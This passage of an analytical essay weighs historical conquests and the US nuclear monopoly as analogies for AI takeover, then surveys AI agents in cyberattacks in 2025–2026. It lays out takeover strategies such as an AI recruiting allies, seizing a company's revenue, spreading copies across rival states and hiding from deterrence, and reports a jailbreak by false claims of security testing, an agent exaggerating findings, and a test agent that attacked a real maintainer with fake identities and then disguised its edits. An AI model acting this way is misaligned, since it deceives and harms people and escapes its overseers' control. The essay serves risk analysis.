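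In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rose up and drove the small Spanish force out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, many of them from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took the city. Smallpox had meanwhile killed many people on both sides.

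### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was answering people who thought that an AI would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He argues that the conquerors had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew very little about the places they invaded, and spent much of their time fighting one another. They still won, with technology and diplomacy that were better than their opponents' but not vastly better.

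Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He attributes the Spaniards' success to experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done to Moctezuma, while Atahualpa had no similar examples to learn from.

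Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who captured a string of important ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles the enemy had more cannons. Neither plague nor civil war explains his success.

If this is right, an AI could take over without inventing anything as exotic as self-replicating nanobots. Kokotajlo suggests that better software for flying drones, shooting down missiles, hacking and propaganda might be enough. He admits that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but thinks greater intelligence might make up for that. This is probably the weakest step in the argument. The Spaniards learned by making mistakes on islands, where failure had minor consequences. An AI could read about every conquest in history and run simulations, but it couldn't practise on a small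 country without alerting the others.

### Allies and disease

Many historians reject Kokotajlo's starting question of how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. Matthew Restall (2023, first published in 2003), in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that Indigenous and Black fighters vastly outnumbered the Spaniards they fought beside. Indigenous people saw the war as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls the question misleading. Restall now thinks even the phrase "native allies" gives the Spaniards too much credit, since local leaders often made the alliances for their own purposes.

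The precedent is just as worrying even though 500 men did not beat an empire on their own. The Tlaxcalans and other Indigenous groups supplied nearly all the soldiers in 1521, yet the Spaniards ended up in charge. When Cortés's beaten survivors reached Tlaxcala in 1520, its leaders could probably have killed them all, but they bargained instead because they wanted help against the Aztecs. People who could switch off an AI might likewise keep it running because they want its help against their rivals.

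Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about disease. After Matthew Barnett and others objected that he had underrated it, he qualified his claim that small forces can win by adding "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later read three long histories and withdrew the caveat.

The caveat about disease seems worth keeping. The epidemic in Peru killed the emperor, whose sons then went to war with each other. In Mexico, smallpox arrived too late to explain how Cortés captured Moctezuma, but it killed Moctezuma's successor before the final siege. An empire's strength doesn't fall in proportion to deaths. If an army loses its emperor and many of its officers within a few months, the survivors may not know whom to obey. An empire ten thousand times stronger than its invaders therefore might not still be a thousand times stronger after disease killed nine tenths of its people.

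An AI can't catch smallpox, so it might benefit from a pandemic as the Spaniards did, or even start one. But until it was self-sufficient, it would need the people who ran the power stations to stay alive.

*Empires of the Weak* (Sharman, 2019) argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century, and that in Asia and Africa they mostly deferred to strong local rulers. Those rulers cared about land and were largely indifferent to war and trade at sea, according to the New York Journal of Books' review of the book. Albuquerque may therefore have won so much for Portugal partly because the great empires weren't trying very hard to keep it. An AI might likewise find it easy to gain control of things that governments don't value much, but that would not give it control of their armies.

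The speed of the conquests also depended on how the victims were governed. The historian Alistair Hennessy notes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic and forest peoples remained unconquered for centuries. An invader who captured Atahualpa could give orders to an empire, but peoples without a central ruler had nobody comparable to capture. The world today is somewhere in between, because it has no single ruler but most of its governments are far more centralised than the Inca state was.

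Technological leads also shrank once war had begun. Dyck describes R. Alan Covey's account of Incas who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The Incas learned quickly, but by then they had already lost their capital and their emperor.

### The expeditions that failed

Another worry is that Kokotajlo chose cases in which the small force won. He replies that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within a few decades can't be a coincidence. He also points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he didn't pick two successes from a long list of similar targets.

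This is a good reply about targets, but he counts empires rather than attempts. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés defeated in 1520, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four members of the expedition returned to Spanish territory. Dyck mentions two other ventures that general histories tend to omit or mention only briefly. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of his people froze to death in the Andes, and he then found that another Spaniard had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, began to govern Venezuela in 1528 and had lost it by 1556. Child's war in Bengal should also be counted.

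Some of these failures are weaker evidence than others. Alvarado lost to the weather and to a rival Spaniard, and the Incas of the north still lost their land. But together the failures suggest that Cortés and Pizarro were unusual, and that a typical expedition with similar men and weapons was much less likely to conquer an empire.

A low chance of success matters less if there are many attempts. Suppose that one expedition in ten succeeds and that the results are independent. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is then:

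1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Spain could let adventurers keep trying because they paid most of the costs and suffered most of the casualties. An AI's attempts would probably not be independent, because a failed one would warn people and make the next one harder. How much harder would depend on how people responded. The Mughals had beaten the Company by 1690 and could have expelled it for good, but they fined it and let it resume trading, presumably because they valued the trade. Governments might be just as forgiving towards a profitable AI whose first attempt had done little damage.

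### What carries over to an AI

An AI could recruit allies as Clive and Cortés did, if it were about as persuasive as they were. It could offer one government help against another, or help one faction in a company defeat its rivals, and it could make many such offers at once. Kruel's critic had a similar strategy in mind for Rome. Recruiting allies also solves the ammunition problem, because the allies already have weapons and factories.

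An AI could also use each gain to fund the next. The equivalent of Bengal might be a large company that had come to rely on an AI to run its finances. The AI could spend that company's revenue on more chips, or on favours for people who might protect it. The East India Company's example suggests that this could happen gradually. But the AI would be drawing its revenue under existing laws and auditors, whereas the East India Company had taken over tax collection itself.

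The conquerors' greatest advantage was a safe home base. No Aztec or Bengali ruler could attack Seville or London, so a beaten expedition could retreat and another could follow. An AI would lack this advantage because its data centres stand inside the countries it would have to defeat. Copies in several countries would give it some protection, particularly if those countries were enemies that would not cooperate to shut it down.

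Most of the conquerors also had the support of a state. Kokotajlo thinks that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their meetings with emperors partly because they claimed to represent a great king. At Plassey, 600 of Clive's 3,000 men belonged to the British army, not the Company. An AI acting against every government would have no such help, though one acting on behalf of a government would.

Finally, the conquerors had bodies, so Pizarro's men could seize Atahualpa themselves. An AI would need people or robots to do that. The Company's history shows that these people need not share their employer's aims. The Company had relatively few British soldiers, and it kept the loyalty of a much larger Indian army by paying it more reliably than most local rulers paid theirs. Soldiers in its Madras army could retire on half pay after 22 years. An AI with enough money could do something similar, perhaps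 through a company whose staff didn't know who was giving the orders. But when much of the Bengal army rebelled in 1857, Britain had other troops to send against it. An AI whose human soldiers rebelled would need robots, or a second group of people willing to fight the first.

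## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The conquerors of Mexico and Bengal had somewhat better weapons than their opponents. The United States had a far larger advantage for four years from August 1945, because no other country could make an atomic bomb. It still didn't take over the world, either because it couldn't or because it chose not to. If it couldn't, even a huge lead in weapons may not be enough for an AI to take over.

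### Bombs and bombers

In September 1945 American air force planners worked out how many atomic bombs they would need to defeat any other great power, and asked for at least 123 and preferably 466. The United States then had enough material for one or two. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb), thought the request was excessive. The stockpile stayed below 123 bombs for more than three years.

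Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher stockpile numbers than the official count in the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

| Bombs in the stockpile | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 |
| Gartner | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 | 369 |

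From 1946 on, the official numbers are probably for the middle of each year and Gartner's for the end. In date order, the later numbers from the two sources form a smooth series: 50, 110, 170, 235, 299, 369.

Production was slow at first because many scientists went home after the war and engineers shut down one of the three plutonium reactors in 1946 to keep it from wearing out. In April 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. Output rose after tests in 1948 proved designs that needed less plutonium and uranium.

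The bombs were also hard to use. Each weighed about 4.5 tonnes, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. The crew then had to lower it into a pit, roll the aircraft over the pit and hoist the bomb inside. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry the bombs, all based in New Mexico, and they could reach most Soviet targets only from airfields overseas. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, in early 1949, no crew completed the mission as planned.

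### What the planners expected

By 1949 the American plan for war with the Soviet Union began with atomic attacks on 70 cities over about 30 days, reportedly using 133 bombs. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) estimated in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* what the attacks would achieve if every bomb reached its target. They were six officers, two from each service, so the air force's enthusiasm for bombing and the navy's doubts about it should have roughly balanced.

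They expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40% of its capacity, though not permanently, and the armed forces would soon run short of fuel. But they did not expect the government to surrender or lose control of the country, and they thought the bombing would make most Soviet citizens more determined to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East before the shortages slowed it down.

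About 27 million Soviet people had died in the Second World War, roughly ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths from an atomic attack, and the state had survived. The military chiefs who received the report accepted its estimate of industrial damage but thought nobody could firmly predict the psychological effects, which seems fair.

Harmon and colleagues expected a long war in which the bomb would be a major advantage but armies would still do much of the fighting. They wanted the air force to be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible, because they thought an early attack would help other American and allied forces and greatly reduce their losses.

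### The Baruch Plan and preventive war

The United States also tried to turn its monopoly into an international one. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country, and no great power could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

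The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. Each side preferred the order that favored it. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb project and admit inspectors while the Americans still had a stockpile. It could also expect to be outvoted in an authority dominated by American allies. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December 1946, ten members supported the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto then blocked it in the Security Council.

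Some people wanted the United States to use or threaten force while it alone had the bomb. Groves wrote in 1945 that if America were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking it soon. President Harry Truman rejected preventive war, and in 1950 his government suspended an air force general who had publicly advocated it.

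On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, in Kazakhstan. Soviet scientists had closely copied the American plutonium bomb, using a design supplied by spies in the Manhattan Project. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test a few days later. The CIA had thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953.

### Inability and unwillingness

Until about 1948, the United States lacked the means to take over the world, which is enough to explain why it didn't. It had a few dozen bombs and 30 suitable aircraft, too few to conquer the Soviet Union, whatever its president wanted. The monopoly didn't let it dictate terms either. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they couldn't carry atomic bombs.

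Some of this inability came from the government's choices. It sent most of its soldiers home in 1945 and 1946, and it could have paid for more reactors and bombers. Bostrom therefore suggests in *Superintelligence* that the United States may have had, or been able to get, a decisive strategic advantage. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and then threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear programme. He also thinks it might have succeeded in bargaining for a world authority with no veto.

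Bostrom attributes American restraint to features of human groups that an AI might lack. Leaders are unsure of their odds, disagree with one another, and often care more about keeping what they have than about gaining the whole world. Katja Grace's summary of the chapter says that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use that advantage to take control. Larks, a commenter in her reading group, gives the example of a plan that offers a 50% chance of dominating the world and a 50% chance of being destroyed. The United States would probably have refused this gamble, but an AI that cared only about its share of the future might accept it.

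Bostrom's explanation of the restraint is convincing, but his claim about the advantage is less so. Another commenter, Lumifer, objected that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Harmon and colleagues concluded much the same about losing 70 cities. A crash programme would have produced more bombs, but the Soviet Union would probably have noticed and could have occupied Western Europe before the bombs were ready.

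Even if the United States had defeated the Soviet Union, it might not have been able to rule the country afterwards. By 1955 the United States had 2,422 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union only a few hundred, so the Americans could do far more damage than during the monopoly. President Dwight Eisenhower still rejected preventive war. In 1954 he asked what anyone would do with a ruined region stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government or communications. An AI might not care about the ruins, but it would have the same problem if it still needed people to make its chips and generate its power.

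### The conditions for a decisive advantage

The first condition is the size of the lead in everything needed to win. The American bomb was thousands of times as powerful as an ordinary one, but each side also had armies, factories and allies, and the Soviet army was stronger on land. Grace notes that even if the United States could have dominated the world, no small group inside it could easily have done so. An AI project would start as a small group unless a government backed it.

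The lead must also last long enough for its owner to produce weapons in quantity:

time to use the advantage = length of the lead − time to produce enough weapons

The United States first tested a nuclear weapon in July 1945, about 49.5 months before the Soviet Union did. If "enough" means the 133 bombs in the war plan, and the two counts fit together as they seem to, the United States had enough around March 1949, after about 44 months. Its monopoly lasted about five and a half more months, and during that time its own officers thought the attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender. If 300 bombs were necessary, the United States did not have enough until 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

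How much of its lead an AI could use would depend on the weapon. It could copy a program for breaking into computers almost instantly, so it could use the program for nearly the whole lead. Drones would take longer to produce because they need factories, and a new kind of weapon may need new factories.

Rivals must also fail to notice in time or be unable to respond. Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project long before Truman told him of a new weapon in July 1945, and the Soviet Union increased its own effort to build a bomb right after Hiroshima. An AI could hide a program more easily than a government could hide reactors, but testing the program might reveal it.

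Finally, rivals must be unable to retaliate. The Soviet Union had no bomb before 1949, but attacking it would still have been very dangerous because its army could threaten Western Europe. An AI would also face the nuclear weapons of several countries, unless it had nothing those weapons could hit.

### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual change

Many people expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as steam power did, and think this would stop any one project from getting far ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo challenged this view in 2019. He assumed that the change would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and argued as follows:

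1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have taken over the world. Kokotajlo thinks the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910.
2. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is worth as much as 30 years used to be.
3. Technology projects often have leads of that length today.
4. A project could keep its lead for a few years by hoarding its own discoveries while using everybody else's public ones.

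One commenter disputed the first step, arguing that the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough fuel for German tanks, so they would have stopped, like Kruel's machine gunners in Rome. The commenter also cited the American failure in Afghanistan despite a lead of roughly 30 years. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have captured Western Europe's industry before its own economy collapsed. Neither could show whether Germany would have had enough fuel to get that far.

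Kokotajlo later found a more serious flaw in the fourth step, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. The two are related like this:

lead in years = ideas ahead ÷ ideas the follower gains per year

Suppose the leading project is 300 ideas ahead and its closest rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If research becomes ten times faster for everybody, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and the same 300 ideas are a lead of only 0.3 years. According to the second step, the project needs a three-year lead at this speed, whereas it needed 30 years at the old speed. Both equal 3,000 ideas, so speeding everybody up brings the project no closer to a decisive advantage.

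If both projects keep all their discoveries secret, the leader gains ideas faster than its rival, because each new idea helps it find the next, but its lead in years stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If most of the progress comes from public research, that research acts like a strong wind behind both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

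Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thinks a gradual change could give one project a decisive advantage. He thinks a company would probably need to do only 30% of the relevant research at the start of a change lasting several years. Paul Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not have to fight its government. It might gain control of the government through lobbying and activism aided by advanced technology, perhaps after its own AIs had taken over the company.

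Theft could shorten an AI developer's lead even further. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, because it also needed uranium, reactors and factories. A rival that stole a finished AI model could run it the same day on chips it already owned. The rival might take longer to learn how to improve the model, so the original developer could keep some of its lead.

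### How fast research and weapons can go

In 2022 James Fodor, a critic of takeover scenarios, questioned whether more thinking would produce a large lead. Like PhilGoetz, he points out that science has not obviously become faster, although the number of papers published each year has risen more than a hundredfold in about 70 years. Like Kelly, he thinks progress depends heavily on data, but he adds that it also needs the right institutions and earlier ideas to build on. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that a shortage of clever people had not delayed it.

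Fodor also rejects the comparison with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the program can play any number of games. A scientist can't find out how a new material behaves that way. AI's recent success in mathematics fits this distinction, because a computer can check a proof much as it can score a game.

Weapons take longer still to develop. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to full production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and equip. Fodor argues that a new weapon requires materials, machinery, tests, and skills that its makers can learn only by building it. He expects even a very capable AI to need years to build something like a nanofactory, a machine that assembles products from molecules. An AI that wanted to kill most of humanity with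 a microbe would also need laboratory experiments, because its first attempt would have to work.

Kokotajlo replied that an AI could replace much of this trial and error with better planning. People who already know a video game well can finish it far faster than other good players, and engineers build a familiar machine faster than a new one. An AI could also choose whichever of several possible weapons needed the fewest experiments. He expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots to take between a day and five years. The longer end of that range isn't very far from Fodor's view, and Kokotajlo didn't show in his reply that the shorter end is possible.

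The Manhattan Project partly supports both of them. It produced a new weapon in about three years, much faster than Fodor's modern examples, which suggests that peacetime procurement is a poor guide to what an urgent project can do. But it employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and roughly 90% of the money went on factories and on making uranium and plutonium. Cleverer physicists might have avoided some expensive mistakes, but they would still have needed the factories. An AI could probably speed up a project like this if a government gave it factories and workers, but without them it couldn't build a bomb even if it knew how.

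### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that noticed a dangerous project could try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers can already do this to one another. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the usual term for nuclear deterrence. They say no government would let a rival gain complete dominance through AI, or want a rival to lose control of such an AI. A state should therefore expect others to sabotage any project that came close to either outcome, and might decide not to start one.

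They describe a ladder of possible actions, from least to most serious:

1. Spy on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Secretly steal the model, damage its training or make chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants by computer.
4. Bomb the data centres or power plants.
5. Attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

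Hendrycks and colleagues think attacking an AI project is much easier than defending one. Data centres above ground can't withstand modern missiles, and building them underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Spies or hackers could also sabotage the project during construction. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI inspectors might check a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules.

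There are precedents for the underlying fear. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union likewise seems to have preferred stealing from the Manhattan Project to sabotaging it. A government that can copy a rival's AI may see more benefit in running the model than in destroying it.

The main criticism of the proposal is that governments would not know when to attack. Nuclear deterrence is a threat to respond to an unmistakable event, whereas sabotage would have to come before the dangerous AI existed or soon afterwards. Training a new model for customers looks much like training one for domination, and an improvement in software might not be visible from outside. The CIA expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came, even though reactors and test sites are much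 harder to hide than code. A government that waited for good evidence might act too late, but attacking on weak evidence could start the war it wanted to avoid. Inspections would reduce this problem, but rivals who distrusted each other would have to agree to them. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, as Stuxnet did in Iran.

The proposal is also weaker against an AI that acts covertly on its own, because deterrence depends on a government knowing what it is doing and fearing the consequences. If an AI in a commercial data centre secretly planned a takeover, its developer and government might not know, so threatening them would not make them stop it. Rivals might see only an ordinary business with many customers. The AI might fear an attack on its data centre, but if it expected nobody to connect it with the plan, that fear would give it a reason to hide better rather than give up.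 The threat could still lead governments to inspect their own AI projects more carefully, since a rival might bomb a project that its owners wrongly believed was under control.

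## AI agents in cyberattacks, 2025 and 2026

There is more evidence of what AI can do in hacking than in any other part of an intelligence agency's work. In September 2025, an AI agent used by state-backed spies was still inventing passwords that didn't work. By December 2026, AI agents were breaking into a carefully secured test network without human help.

### A Chinese espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful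 of them.

Human operators chose the targets. Their software then split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, and gave these to copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators told Claude they worked for security companies that were testing defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by usefulness.

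Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People decided when to move from looking around to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If the longer reviews went with the longer jobs, one person who did nothing else could supervise 24 to 30 such break-ins at once. This kind of help would have been useful to the NSA's hackers in 2011, who had too few staff to exploit most of the machines they had already got into.

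However, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so people had to check everything. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, which suggests that AI was replacing labour more than rare expertise. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days, but by then the group seems to have handed some of its access to other teams.

Intelligence agencies rarely reveal which tools they use, so this may be the best-documented case of a state's hackers relying on a leading AI model. Anthropic could study it only because the hackers used Anthropic's service, and would have seen nothing if they had run a different model on their own hardware.

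### Claude Mythos Preview and zero-days

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published these results, so it kept the details of those secret.

A modern browser has several layers of protection, and an attacker usually needs to combine a few flaws to get through them all. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they and others at Anthropic had been most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn separate flaws into working pieces of an attack and then combine the pieces into a complete one. Anthropic therefore held back a general release and offered the model through Project Glasswing, a restricted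 programme meant to help defenders.

Zero-days used to be scarce enough that the NSA bought them. A stock of these secret flaws is less useful if anyone with a good enough model can find new ones in a few weeks, and it may shrink if software makers use the same model to find and fix them.

### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures hacking ability in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. NIST, the US standards agency, also uses this range. It says the range has about 20 computers in four separate parts of a network, and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control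 system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

AISI reported the first complete solution of The Last Ones in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave better scores for a newer version of the model that solved it. AISI published results for a much harder range, called Zero Energy, in December.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete solutions |
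|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

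Scores on long attacks can rise quickly because small improvements in reliability add up. Suppose that every step of The Last Ones is equally hard and that one failure ends the attack. Then:

0.963^32 ≈ 0.30

0.984^32 ≈ 0.60

Under these assumptions, a model that went from succeeding at 96.3% of steps to 98.4% would complete attacks twice as often, which is the same improvement as between April and May.

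AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits properly.

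The Zero Energy range was supposed to last longer. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route built in for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before.

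AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the models ran without the safeguards OpenAI normally applies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits of the test. A mistake in the setup gave the models more access than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks and had no real users. The result is good evidence that these models can take over a network from the inside, but it can't show whether they could have got in from outside or stayed hidden.

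OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking, its highest level. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the older Astra model, found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy, and a military network might be even harder to attack.

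The scores also bear on premise 3, that speed and copies do not by themselves give an AI the abilities of a great institution. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The two newer models never failed in a completed run. They seem to have succeeded because they were better models, and many copies of the older one might have achieved much less. Sceptics can fairly say that their premise still holds. But developers replaced the weaker model within months, so the premise gives little reassurance about the next model.

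### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026 an AI agent attacked people outside a test. The test was an AISI hacking challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines and stopped the tests within about an hour.

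AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs in which AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was a run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

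Mythos 5 had no instructions about whether to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible unless the agent went beyond the test. The mistake can't fully explain the attacks, because agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. The agents cooperated in this modest way without anyone arranging it, but they all had the same task, and public messages would be a poor way to organise a secret plan.

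Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation to find out whether Mythos 5 would stop if it had better information. The model was continuing its task from a summary of its earlier work, and they added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

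Yet when they asked Mythos 5 about the situation separately, about four of these pieces of information were usually enough for it to say that attacking would harm a real person. Its reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred from a file for AI coding tools that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such tools. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a kind of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish its task.

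They then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. Some of the later Claude models behaved much better, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so they may not be as safe as they look. GPT-6 Astra's result is also difficult to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results from its tools were fake.

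Other tests also reached real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), most of these models got in by basic means, such as using exposed passwords.

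### Real attacks in autumn 2026

In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, in several sectors. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. One such tool was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

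The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new, and that the tools didn't let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't. AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits NIST's test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Many criminals are probably using models much weaker than the Astra models.

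In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC blamed organisations for saving money on technology and not fixing long-standing weaknesses that AI could now find.

### AI and the strongest state hackers

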